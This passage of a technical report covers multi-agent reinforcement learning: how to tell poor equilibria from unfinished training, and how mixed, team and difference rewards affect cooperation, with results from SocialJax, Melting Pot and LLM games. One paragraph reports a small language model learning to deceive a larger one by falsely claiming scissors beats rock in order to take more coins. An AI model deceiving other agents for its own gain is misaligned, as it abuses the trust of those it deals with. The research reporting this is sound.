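The no-regret guarantee also does little to rule out poor outcomes. In the stag hunt, both pure equilibria are coarse correlated equilibria, and so is any mixture of the two. An agent with no regret earns at least 2 per round on average, because always hunting hare would have earned it that much. A run that ends at the hare equilibrium therefore satisfies the guarantee.

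In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent's average regret can vanish only if the agent almost stops cooperating. Regret treats the co-player's moves as fixed, so in every round where the agent cooperated, defecting would have earned it at least 1 more. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that almost always defects earns about 1 per round, although steady cooperation would have earned 3. Regret leaves out the effect of an agent's actions on its co-player's later moves, which is the only thing that makes cooperation worthwhile.

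Convergence to a Nash equilibrium is harder to guarantee. A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent's updates depend on its own reward function and on what the agents do, but not on the co-players' reward functions. Independent learning with individual rewards is uncoupled. Garrido-Merchán presents a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell about uncoupled rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time and respond only to the current policies. No such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that randomness and a memory of two rounds are enough for an uncoupled rule to reach an equilibrium in every game that has one without randomised actions, so separate rewards do not always prevent convergence.

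Some classes of game have stronger convergence guarantees. Martucci and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, with large enough batches, in weakly acyclic games. In such a game, agents that switch to a best reply one at a time can always reach an equilibrium by some sequence of switches. Because the agents keep exploring, each policy in the result is a best reply among policies with the same amount of randomness. The stag hunt and every team game without randomised policies are weakly acyclic. Learners can still converge to a poor equilibrium in both, so even with a proof that training will settle, the designer has to work out the basins of attraction.

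## Telling a poor equilibrium from unfinished training

When a training run with individual rewards levels off at low welfare, the agents may have reached a poor equilibrium, in which case more training won't help. They may instead still be learning, but too slowly for the reward curve to show it. Or higher welfare may not be possible in that environment.

Reward can fall during training and later recover, so someone who looks only at the reward curve can mistake a temporary low for the final outcome. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained independent learners on an early version of Harvest, where apples never grow back in a stripped area. At first the agents wandered almost at random and left plenty of apples. As they became better at finding apples, they stripped the area in every episode, and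 total reward fell. It began to recover once agents learned to remove rivals from the game with a beam, which left fewer agents harvesting.

### Compare welfare with a run on the summed reward

The simplest check is to train the same agents again on the sum of all their rewards, with the same algorithm, networks and number of training steps, and compare the welfare of the two runs. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this with PPO in nine gridworld games for two to seven agents. They also tried partly shared rewards, and the last column gives the highest average return at any degree of sharing.

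| Game | Individual reward | Summed reward | Highest at any degree of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | 1,780 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | 741 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | 415 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 227 | 260 |

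Agents trained on individual rewards earned much less than agents trained on the summed reward in all nine games, so better outcomes were attainable. But the summed-reward result is only a lower bound on what agents could reach. In Clean Up, agents with partly shared rewards earned nearly twice as much as those with the full sum. A summed reward is noisy, and team games also have poor equilibria, so a summed-reward run can itself be unfinished or settle in a poor equilibrium.

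For the same reason, we can conclude little from two equally low scores. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on two cooking games in which players have to follow recipes together. Neither individual nor shared rewards produced agents that scored above random, so there is no gap between the runs only because both failed.

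Counting what the agents do can show whether a gap in total return comes from a lack of skill. In Coins, an agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Each coin of an agent's own colour therefore adds 1 to the total return, and each coin of the wrong colour subtracts 1. Guo and colleagues report that agents with individual rewards took about 101 coins of their own colour and had a total return of 39, so they must also have taken about 62 of the wrong colour. Their total of 163 coins is almost the same as the 164 that agents with the summed reward took. The agents with individual rewards were just as good at collecting coins, so more practice at collecting would not have closed the gap.

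### Freeze the co-players and retrain one agent

A welfare gap shows that the group could do better together, but not whether one agent could gain alone. The designer can check this with the retraining test mentioned earlier, which freezes every policy except one and trains that agent further on its own reward. If the agents share one network, as in the main SocialJax runs, the designer has to train a separate copy of it, because updating the shared network would change the co-players too.

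The result to report is the agent's reward after retraining minus its reward before, measured over new episodes with the same frozen co-players. Only a gain clearly larger than the noise is evidence that the agents were not at an equilibrium.

For example, two stag hunters in the previous section gradually learn to hunt hare. At the third step, each hunts stag with probability 0.30 and earns 1.97. If one were retrained while the other stayed frozen, it would learn to hunt hare every time and earn 2.30, a gain of 0.33, so training is unfinished. At the sixth step, both always hunt hare and earn 2.00, and retraining gains nothing. The retraining test distinguishes the two steps much more clearly than the reward curve, because the rewards are nearly equal. The gain at the third step comes from hunting hare more often, so finishing the training would not help the group.

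*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) treats the reward of a retrained agent as only a lower bound on what a perfect reply would earn, because the learner may miss an improvement. The bound can still be informative. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, equally good players would each score 14.3% on average, but a retrained agent scored at least 54% against one fixed policy.

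In Melting Pot, retraining sometimes failed to find a better reply. Leibo and colleagues trained agents they call exploiters against fixed co-players for up to a billion steps. In some competitive games, the exploiters scored lower than agents that had never met those co-players. The fixed co-players were too strong for a beginner to learn from, while the other agents had improved gradually against partners of their own level.

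Clean Up poses a similar problem. In SocialJax, apples grow only if at least three cooperators clean the river, and agents with individual rewards earn nothing. An agent retrained beside six frozen co-players that hardly clean might never see an apple, so it would have no reward to learn from. If it doesn't improve, that could mean no agent can do better by changing its behavior alone, or that this one never cleaned for long enough to find out. The designer could test this by scripting one agent to clean for most of the episode and then harvest.

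Using two kinds of learner makes a missed improvement less likely. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes a new agent that treats the frozen policy as a black box, and an agent that starts from the frozen agent's own networks. The second can already play the game, but it may have nearly stopped exploring and so miss a very different strategy. The new agent explores more but has to learn the whole game. The larger of the two gains is the better estimate of the possible improvement.

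Agents in different positions need separate tests. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained a separate learner for each of three seats, with fixed copies of the agent in the other two. Against later versions of the agent, the learner's reward dropped to about 0.25 units per round. A drop like this during training suggests that the policies are getting closer to an equilibrium. But more training doesn't guarantee one. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) reports that PPO agents in two-player zero-sum games did not appear to become harder to exploit as training went on.

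Agents may play badly even when none of them can gain by changing its own policy. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns that agents could be hard to exploit because they all play prearranged moves and unite against any agent that deviates. Agents in a mixed-motive game could sustain a wasteful routine in the same way, so the designer also needs the welfare comparison.

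### Start from cooperative policies

The designer can look for a better equilibrium in the same game by taking the policies from the summed-reward run, switching every agent back to its individual reward and continuing training. If the agents keep cooperating, the original run probably reached a poor outcome because of its initial policies, as can happen in the stag hunt. A temporary push towards cooperation may then be enough.

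If cooperation breaks down, the designer should freeze the cooperative policies and retrain one agent against them. If that agent increases its own reward, the cooperative policies are not an equilibrium. If it doesn't, but cooperation still breaks down when all the agents learn, exploration or noisy updates may be moving the agents too far from the cooperative policies for learning to bring them back.

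Even if these policies fail, a different cooperative policy could be stable, as tit-for-tat can be in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Training on a summed reward reinforces retaliation against defection only if retaliation raises the total.

| Welfare compared with summed-reward run | Retraining one agent | Cooperative start | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | Clear gain | Not yet needed | Training is unfinished, though more of it may not raise welfare |
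| Much lower | No gain found | Survives | A poor equilibrium, with a better outcome that learners can sustain |
| Much lower | No gain found | Breaks down, and one retrained agent gains | A poor equilibrium, and the cooperative policies tried are not an equilibrium |
| About the same | No gain found | Not informative | The agents found a good outcome, or both runs failed |

The Schelling diagrams in SocialJax offer a quicker but weaker test. Guo and colleagues used policies from the summed-reward runs as cooperators and those from the individual-reward runs as defectors, and played them together for 30 episodes. In Clean Up, Coop Mining and the prisoner's dilemma arena, defectors earned more than cooperators if enough co-players cooperated. In the other six games, an agent did better by cooperating when all its co-players cooperated.

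Coins is a surprising member of those six, because an agent loses nothing by also taking its co-player's coins if the co-player never retaliates, and Guo and colleagues themselves list Coins as a prisoner's dilemma. Their defectors had trained against other defectors, so they may not show how much an agent could gain by defecting against a cooperator. Retraining one agent against frozen cooperators would be a better test.

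### Repeat over seeds, and report the discount factor and memory

How a run ends depends on its start and on chance, so the designer should repeat it with different random seeds and report every result. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used eight seeds to test Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, in a game where greedy play earns 27.5 per round. The runs earned a mean of 41.6 per round, with a standard deviation of 8.5, but two of the eight ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the mean does not represent either group.

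Piche and colleagues found that, in the two bad runs, the probabilities used in training no longer matched those of the text the models were generating, which led to poor updates. The models then often failed to follow the required format, and slow generation left less time for training. Low welfare can therefore come from a technical fault, so the designer should read some of the agents' output before analysing equilibria.

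The discount factor and the network's memory belong in the report because they help determine which equilibria exist. In their 2017 study, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, a patient agent gives more weight to the apples it can collect later by removing its rival now. Patience has the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The networks in the study also chose actions based only on the current view, so they could hardly reward a co-player for earlier cooperation.

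Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a rival with the beam is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Peaceful agents in Gathering may therefore not have learned to aim yet. When beam use changed during training, it almost always increased. Cooperation can also be a sign of unfinished training, so it is worth retraining one agent even when welfare is high.

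### Measure equality and sustainability

Total reward does not show who received it. For its measure of equality, Melting Pot follows Perolat and colleagues:

Q = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ).

Here m is the number of agents and rᵢ is agent i's total reward, with negative totals counted as zero. Q is 1 if two agents earn 4 each and 0.5 if they earn 10 and 0. Leibo and colleagues state that Q is 0 if only one agent earns anything, but the formula gives 1/m, or 0.125 for eight agents. This makes scores from groups of different sizes hard to compare. Counting negative totals as zero also hides losses, so rewards of 10, 10 and −50 give the same Q as 10, 10 and 0.

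Total reward per episode also doesn't show how much of the resource remains at the end. Perolat and colleagues measured sustainability by the average time at which agents collect their rewards. This average is about 100 if agents pick 100 apples steadily during the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode, and about 500 if they spread the same harvest over the whole episode.

Guo and colleagues instead counted the apples left on the map. In Harvest: Open, agents with individual rewards left 0.9 on average, and agents with the summed reward left 23.7. Agents trained to favour their co-players' rewards over their own left 37.7. However, their return was only 255, compared with 420 for the summed reward, because they harvested too little. A sustainability measure should therefore be reported alongside welfare, not instead of it.

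### Language models that learn to be greedy

Language models start training with habits learned from text and earlier fine-tuning, which might make them more cooperative than randomly initialised networks. Piche and colleagues tested whether this prevents poor outcomes. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of one of three games:

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs were the same as in the table at the start of this report. Piche and colleagues renamed the actions A and B so that the models could not easily recognise the game.
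- **Split No-Comm:** The agents divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents can see all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split:** The agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each sends one message before they make their claims at the same time.

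In the two splitting games, if the agents claim more than there is, they share it in proportion to their claims.

The learning algorithm was a multi-agent version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method. It runs several games from the same random seed and scores each one by comparing its return with the average return of the others. With individual rewards, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families converged to greedy play in all three games.

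In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began with a higher average reward than greedy play would earn, then gradually fell to the greedy level. In the splitting games, Qwen models briefly did better before falling back, while Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

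The drift in the prisoner's dilemma resembles the test that starts from cooperative policies, and cooperation did not survive. The game may still have a cooperative equilibrium, because the models may have cooperated at first whatever the other player did, which is easy to exploit. A known last round could also undermine cooperation, but Piche and colleagues report that making the game length random did not change the results.

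Trust-and-Split provides the clearest comparison between the two rewards. Qwen agents trained on individual rewards earned 27.5 each per round, and those trained on the summed reward earned 49.9. The first figure is the average when both agents claim all ten coins, since each then gets five, worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other. The second is just below the maximum average of 50, which agents reach when the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins, worth 100.

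The arithmetic also shows that the greedy agents had reached an equilibrium. If a co-player always claims ten coins, an agent gets the largest share by claiming ten as well, so more training would not have helped. A better equilibrium probably exists, since a learner trained on its own reward against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate with them.

Playing the two kinds of agent against each other gives the following rewards per round, with the row agent's first:

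| | Trained on summed reward | Trained on individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on summed reward** | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Trained on individual reward** | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a lot of fear and very little greed. Against a cooperator, the greedy agent earned only 0.7 more than another cooperator would, but its partner's reward fell by 32.4. Against a greedy agent, a greedy agent earned 10 more than a cooperator would. The true temptation may be larger than 0.7, because the greedy agents had trained against each other rather than against cooperators.

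An agent that plays honestly, claiming all ten coins when it has the winning hand and none otherwise, averages at least 25 against any opponent. The cooperators earned only 17.5, so they must sometimes have claimed fewer than ten coins when they had the winning hand. This weakness was not visible in their near-perfect training score, because their training partners left the coins to whichever agent valued them more.

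### Test the agents with unfamiliar partners

High welfare in training doesn't show that agents will do well with other partners. Du and colleagues stress this problem and say that an agent should cooperate with like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others. Training on a summed reward teaches agents to cooperate but gives them no practice in resisting exploitation, because no agent in the group benefits from exploiting another.

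In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues tested this by training groups of agents on 21 games with three algorithms. Except in zero-sum games, they trained each algorithm once on individual rewards and once on the group's average reward. They then placed the agents in more than 80 test scenarios, most of which include fixed co-players the agents had never met.

Overall, agents trained on the group's reward scored lower in these tests than agents trained on their individual rewards. In versions of the stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two of the algorithms produced agents that did about equally well in training with either reward. But with unfamiliar partners, the agents trained on the group's reward scored closer to random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them, just as greedy agents exploited the cooperators in Trust-and-Split.

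Clean Up was an exception, because only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random. Being able to resist defectors matters little if an agent's group never learns to keep the apples growing. The right training reward therefore depends on the game as well as the likely partners.

The main Melting Pot score also counts only the rewards of the agents under test. The unfamiliar co-players usually earned more when playing with agents trained on the group's reward, so a designer who cares about everyone's welfare might rank the two kinds of agent differently. A company whose agents negotiate for its customers would probably care more about the main score.

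Melting Pot also includes a test that fills every position in the game with copies of one agent. In a game based on chemical reactions, agents trained with one of the algorithms did well together but badly when grouped with copies of themselves, because some had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work. Such a group can have high welfare in training and still fail when one member is missing.

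Training an agent against a frozen partner can reveal weaknesses in that partner that a fixed set of test partners misses. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on its own reward in Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and let it take more of the coins. The larger model ran with low reasoning effort, so the result may not hold when it reasons for longer.

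## Mixing individual and shared rewards

If agents with individual rewards settle on a poor outcome, a designer who is free to set the rewards doesn't have to switch to the full sum. Each agent can instead train on

its own reward + w × the total of its co-players' rewards,

where the designer chooses the weight w. This is the individual reward at w = 0 and the summed reward at w = 1. With two agents, Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial reward is the same mixture on a different scale, with their α = 0.5 corresponding to w = 1. Welfare still means the sum of the original rewards, whatever the agents train on.

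In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the row agent's training reward becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5w > 1 + w, which means w > 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better if 3 + 3w > 5, which means w > 2/3. Whatever the other player does, defection is therefore better when w is below 1/4 and cooperation is better when w is above 2/3. In terms of the four payoffs, fear ends at w = (P − S)/(T − P) and greed ends at w = (T − R)/(R − S). The greed threshold is below 1 in every social dilemma because 2R > T + S, so the summed reward (w = 1) removes greed.

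When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator, which is the reverse of reciprocity. Unless agents randomise, the only equilibria have one cooperator and one defector. Welfare is then 5, compared with 2 when both defect, but the cooperator earns 0 instead of 1. At w = 0.5, the slope of an agent's training reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating is 1 − 1.5p, where p is the co-player's probability of cooperating. Gradient ascent widens any small initial gap between the agents until one always cooperates and the other always defects.

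The stag hunt needs less sharing. An agent prefers to hunt stag when the probability that the other agent does so exceeds (2 − w)/(3 + 3w). This threshold falls from 2/3 at w = 0 to 1/2 at w = 0.2. With any larger weight, two agents that start by choosing at random learn to hunt stag.

### The right incentive with a weak signal

In the ten-agent contribution game, contributing lowers an agent's own reward by 0.8 and raises each of its nine co-players' rewards by 0.2. It changes the agent's mixed reward by −0.8 + 1.8w, which is positive once w is above about 0.44. Each co-player's contribution changes the agent's mixed reward by 0.2 + 0.8w. If co-players each contribute half the time, independently, their choices give the agent's mixed reward a standard deviation of 1.5 × (0.2 + 0.8w).

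| Weight w | Effect of contributing | Spread caused by co-players | Signal-to-noise ratio | Trials of each action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | about 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 24 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 648 |
| 0.75 | +0.55 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 38 |
| 1 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 18 |

At w = 0.5 cooperation pays, but an agent needs 36 times as many trials to detect this as it does with the full sum. The agent's own loss of 0.8 almost cancels the 0.9 it gains from its co-players' rewards, while the noise in the rewards doesn't cancel. A designer who calculates the smallest weight that makes cooperation pay should therefore train with a weight well above it.

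A weight above 1 would make the signal even clearer, with a ratio of 1.04 at w = 2. But agents would then be willing to give up more than their co-players gain, such as 1.5 so that the others get 1 in total. This does no harm in this game, because contributing always raises welfare, but it could in others.

### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who developed difference rewards, proposed judging an agent's reward by its alignment and sensitivity. A reward is aligned if, with co-players' actions held fixed, any change in the agent's action that raises its reward also raises the group's objective. It is sensitive if it depends strongly on the agent's own action and only weakly on co-players' actions. The signal-to-noise ratio is a simple measure of sensitivity. In the contribution game, the individual reward is sensitive but not aligned, and the summed reward is aligned but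 not very sensitive.

A difference reward is the group's total reward minus what the total would have been if this one agent had taken a default action:

D_i = G(a) − G(a_−i, c_i).

Here G is the group's total, a_−i is the co-players' actual actions, and c_i is the agent's default action. The agent can't affect the subtracted term, so changing its action changes D_i and G by the same amount, and the reward is always aligned with the group's total. If the default in the contribution game is not to contribute, D_i is 1 for an agent that contributes and 0 for one that doesn't, whatever the others do. The signal is 1 with no noise, so one trial of each action is enough to tell which is better.

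The difference reward is still noisy when the value of an action depends on what co-players do. In the threshold game, where the project needs five contributors, contributing earns a difference reward of 29 if exactly four co-players contribute and −1 otherwise. Against co-players that contribute half the time, an agent needs about half as many trials with the difference reward as with the summed reward.

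Alignment also means that an agent gains by switching under the difference reward exactly when it would gain under the summed reward, so both rewards have the same equilibria. Difference rewards improve credit assignment, but they don't help agents coordinate, so agents can still get stuck at the worse equilibria of the threshold game and the climbing game.

Difference rewards also require more information. The designer has to know the group's objective and calculate the counterfactual, which is the total under the default action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) notes that this calculation requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset. Choosing the default can also be awkward, since a drone, for example, has no obvious way of doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility instead replaces the default with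 an average over the agent's own policy. In the contribution game, this gives an agent the same signal as COMA.

Castellini and colleagues combined the aristocrat utility with policy gradients. Their method compares immediate rewards and adds up the differences over the episode, whereas COMA compares learned estimates of long-run reward. They tested it on two grid tasks, in which agents either spread out over landmarks or keep a moving prey in sight. With the true reward function, agents always learned good policies in the landmark task. When a network had to learn the reward function, agents still did better than with COMA on both tasks, but in the landmark task they fell short of the best policies as the team grew. In that task, the network predicted rewards poorly for unfamiliar situations, and the counterfactual calculation needs those predictions.

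Castellini and colleagues also try to prove that their signal leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the argument fails in games with more than one step. They treat the subtracted term as independent of the agent's action, although it depends on later states, which the action can change. Suppose an agent cleans the river and a co-player picks an extra apple ten steps later. Replacing only the cleaner's action at the moment of picking doesn't change the reward, so the cleaner gets no credit. A valid counterfactual would have to replay the episode from the moment of cleaning. The two test tasks reward agents at each step for where they are, which may be why the problem didn't appear there.

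### Sharing rewards within smaller teams

Another way to share less is to divide the population into teams and share rewards only within each team. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) tested this with six agents in Cleanup, each trained on its team's average reward. This is equivalent to a weight of 1 on teammates and 0 on everyone else. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than six agents who all shared rewards or who each kept their own.

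The difference came from how the agents divided the work. With full sharing, usually four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples, while with smaller teams two usually cleaned and four picked. The outcome was less equal with three teams of two than with two teams of three, because one pair did no cleaning and benefited from the other pairs' work.

A follow-up paper, *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023), offers two theorems to explain why moderately sized teams do best. The first concerns actions that bring no reward themselves but make rewards available elsewhere. In the paper's example, agents get no reward for visiting a switch, but nobody can collect the reward at a second location until someone has visited the switch.

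An agent with teammates gets a share of whatever they collect while it is at the switch. If each teammate is away from the reward site with probability ζ, the probability that at least one of the n − 1 teammates is there is

1 − ζⁿ⁻¹,

which approaches 1 as the team grows. With ζ = 0.5, it is 50% in a team of two and 88% in a team of four. The theorem states that there is an environment where a larger team makes an agent more likely to receive a reward for an enabling action of this kind.

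However, an idle agent gets the same share at that moment. The theorem shows that rewards arrive more often in larger teams, but an agent still has to learn that visiting the switch helped cause them.

The second theorem states that the information the team's behaviour carries about its reward falls to zero as the team grows. Radke and colleagues argue that the average reward varies less as agents are added, until it is almost the same whatever the agents do. The proof fails for discrete rewards, such as 0 or 1 apples. If ten agents each earn 0 or 1 with equal probability, their average has 11 possible values and carries about 2.7 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a single agent. The average varies less only because the sum is divided by n, and this division removes no information.

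Their conclusion still holds for an individual agent. As a team grows, each agent's action accounts for less of the variation in the shared reward, as it does in the contribution game. Radke and colleagues infer from the two theorems that the best team is the largest one whose reward is still informative enough to learn from. They have no formula for its size, since it depends on the environment.

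### Experiments on team size

Radke and colleagues tested these ideas first in 4-States, which adds two useless locations to the switch and the reward site. Agents used Q-learning, and random moves changed about a third of their steps. A single agent earned 25.2% of the optimal reward, while two agents sharing rewards earned 66.5% of their optimum, about as much as the random moves allow. Larger teams earned a smaller share of their optimum. They visited the switch too often and the reward site too rarely, and their Q-values for different actions were closer together.

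In Cleanup, the average reward was highest with two or four agents. A team of four split into two cleaners and two pickers, and the cleaners worked on different parts of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them covered the same stretch. In Neural MMO, a large simulated world where agents need both food and water, teams of two to four did best and a single agent earned nothing.

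These results are weaker evidence for partial sharing than they may seem. In 4-States and Cleanup, the team was the whole population, so a "team of one" was a lone agent with nobody to share the work, rather than one of several agents with individual rewards. Two agents in 4-States can each stay in one place, while a lone agent has to keep moving between the switch and the reward site. In Neural MMO, teammates shared the food and water they collected as well as their rewards. The apple field in Cleanup stayed the same size, so crowding may explain some of the drop in average reward in larger teams. The 2022 experiment avoids these problems by keeping six agents throughout and changing only how they share rewards.

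### Why partly selfish agents can do better

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) give each agent a weighted sum of three rewards: its own, its team's average and the whole population's average. The three weights, which add up to 1, are the agent's credo. They tested 21 credos in Cleanup, running each one eight times with six agents in three teams of two.

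| Weight on own reward | Weight on team average | Weight on population average | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

The best result was 33% higher than with full sharing. It came from a credo that puts a weight of 0.2 on an agent's own reward and 0.8 on the average reward of all six agents. Because that average includes the agent's own reward, the total weight on its own reward is 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 1/3, and the weight on each co-player's is 0.8/6 = 2/15. This is the mixture at w = 0.4.

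An intermediate weight like this should be easier to learn from in Cleanup than in the contribution game. Contributing in that game is always a sacrifice, so the agent's own reward and its co-players' rewards always pull in opposite directions. In Cleanup, agents must also pick apples, which rewards the picker. An apple adds 1 to the picker's mixed reward at any w, but the noise from co-players' rewards is proportional to w. Lowering w from 1 to 0.4 therefore makes the benefit of picking 2.5 times as large relative to that noise.

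Lowering w has the opposite effect on cleaning. Suppose an agent gives up one apple to clean, and its co-players pick three more as a result. The effect on its mixed reward is 3w − 1, which falls from 2 at w = 1 to 0.2 at w = 0.4. The noise also falls, but by less, so the effect of cleaning is only a quarter as large relative to the noise. An intermediate weight therefore helps a group that has too few pickers under fully shared rewards, and hurts one that has too few cleaners.

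Radke and colleagues found that too few agents picked apples when rewards were fully shared. Four agents cleaned, and the other two picked over 700 apples each. When agents gave their own rewards a weight of 0.2, two cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. Radke and colleagues describe the first outcome as a local optimum that the cleaners had no incentive to leave, because they already received plenty of shared reward. But the reward a cleaner already receives doesn't reduce what it would gain by switching to picking. If one cleaner could have raised the total reward by switching, the agents had not reached an equilibrium, and the retraining test would have shown this.

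These descriptions come from single runs that Radke and colleagues chose as typical. If four of the six agents picked 600 apples each, the average would be 400 per agent, well above the reported 305.5, so some other runs were probably much worse.

The evidence for partial sharing is weaker in other games. In the SocialJax comparison, partial sharing greatly increased the return in Clean Up, but in five of the nine games no degree of sharing did better than using the full sum of all agents' rewards.

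Radke and colleagues also tested credos in a prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams, where each agent could see only which team its partner belonged to. Agents trained on their team's average reward often learned to cooperate with other teams as well. Cooperation between teams was probably not an equilibrium, because helping a member of another team lowers the reward of the helper's own team and brings it nothing in return. In the hardest cases, where helping meant giving up more reward, agents went back to defecting against other teams.

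Their formula for when cooperation is worthwhile has an algebra mistake that makes team rewards look less effective than they are. When cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 5, and half of all partners are teammates, the formula limits the weight on an agent's own reward to about 0.14, with the rest on its team's. The limit should be 1/3 according to their derivation.

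### Estimating how much sharing a game needs

In most environments, nobody can calculate the threshold by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training. In their version of the mixture, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among its co-players. This is equivalent to

w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s).

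The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate. It is 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma above (equivalent to w = 2/3) and 0.2 in the ten-agent contribution game, where agents have to give away 80% of their rewards.

There may also be several thresholds. In an example from Willis and colleagues, a public fund multiplies small contributions by more than large ones. Suppose ten agents share the fund equally, and it multiplies the first part of each contribution by 4 and the rest by 2. Agents contribute the first part when s is below 0.4, but everything only when s is below 0.2.

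Willis and colleagues used three games from Melting Pot and gave each agent its own network. They first trained the agents with no sharing, adding players one at a time, to give the agents every opportunity to become selfish. They then lowered s in stages while continuing to train the same policies. If selfish agents became cooperative at some s, that would suggest cooperation was the only stable outcome at that value. They estimated the self-interest level as the largest s at which welfare was not significantly worse than the best they measured.

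| Game | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Equivalent weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | not a social dilemma | none |

In Commons Harvest, average welfare rose sharply, from 295 at s = 0.33, where runs differed widely, to 540 at s = 0.29, where every run had recovered. In Clean Up it rose more gradually, from 3,646 to 4,173 to 4,613 over three stages. The middle value, at s = 0.29, counts as worse than the best only because Willis and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.1. At the more common 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would rise to between 0.29 and 0.33.

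The estimate also depends on the number of runs, which was five. Fewer or noisier runs make it harder to show that any s is worse than the best, which raises the estimated level. Agents at each lower s had also trained for longer than those at the previous stage, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

Willis and colleagues checked the results with agents that had first learned each game alone and then trained at one fixed value of s. Agents without sharing did not learn to cooperate. In both dilemmas, welfare was higher at the estimated self-interest level than at any other setting, including fully shared rewards. Agents that kept slightly more of their own reward than this level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. These runs provide better evidence than the staged ones that partial sharing can be easier to learn from than full sharing.

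The highest welfare in these experiments was not the best possible. In Commons Harvest, a single agent playing alone collected more apples than seven agents did with any amount of reward sharing. Seven agents with a shared reward could have done better by letting one of them harvest while the other six stayed out of the way.

Agents can fail to learn the more rewarding behaviour even without a conflict of interest, as in Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when its co-players eat the new ones. PPO agents trained with five players from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, even though each would have earned more by eating green ones. Willis and colleagues call this an equilibrium, but in an equilibrium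 no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour. Agents that started in smaller groups, where a green mushroom gives each player more, did learn to eat green mushrooms. Sharing rewards after they had learned this slightly reduced welfare.

### Weights that depend on who is ahead

The mixtures so far give a co-player's reward the same weight whether the agent is ahead of that co-player or behind. Inequity aversion, an idea from economics, makes the weight depend on which is the case. Hughes and colleagues used it in the same study as the Schelling diagrams for Cleanup and Harvest. For two agents, the training reward is the agent's own reward minus β times the amount by which it is ahead, or minus α times the amount by which it is behind. When the agent is ahead, this works like a mixture with w = β/(1 − β). When it is behind, its co-player's reward has a negative weight.

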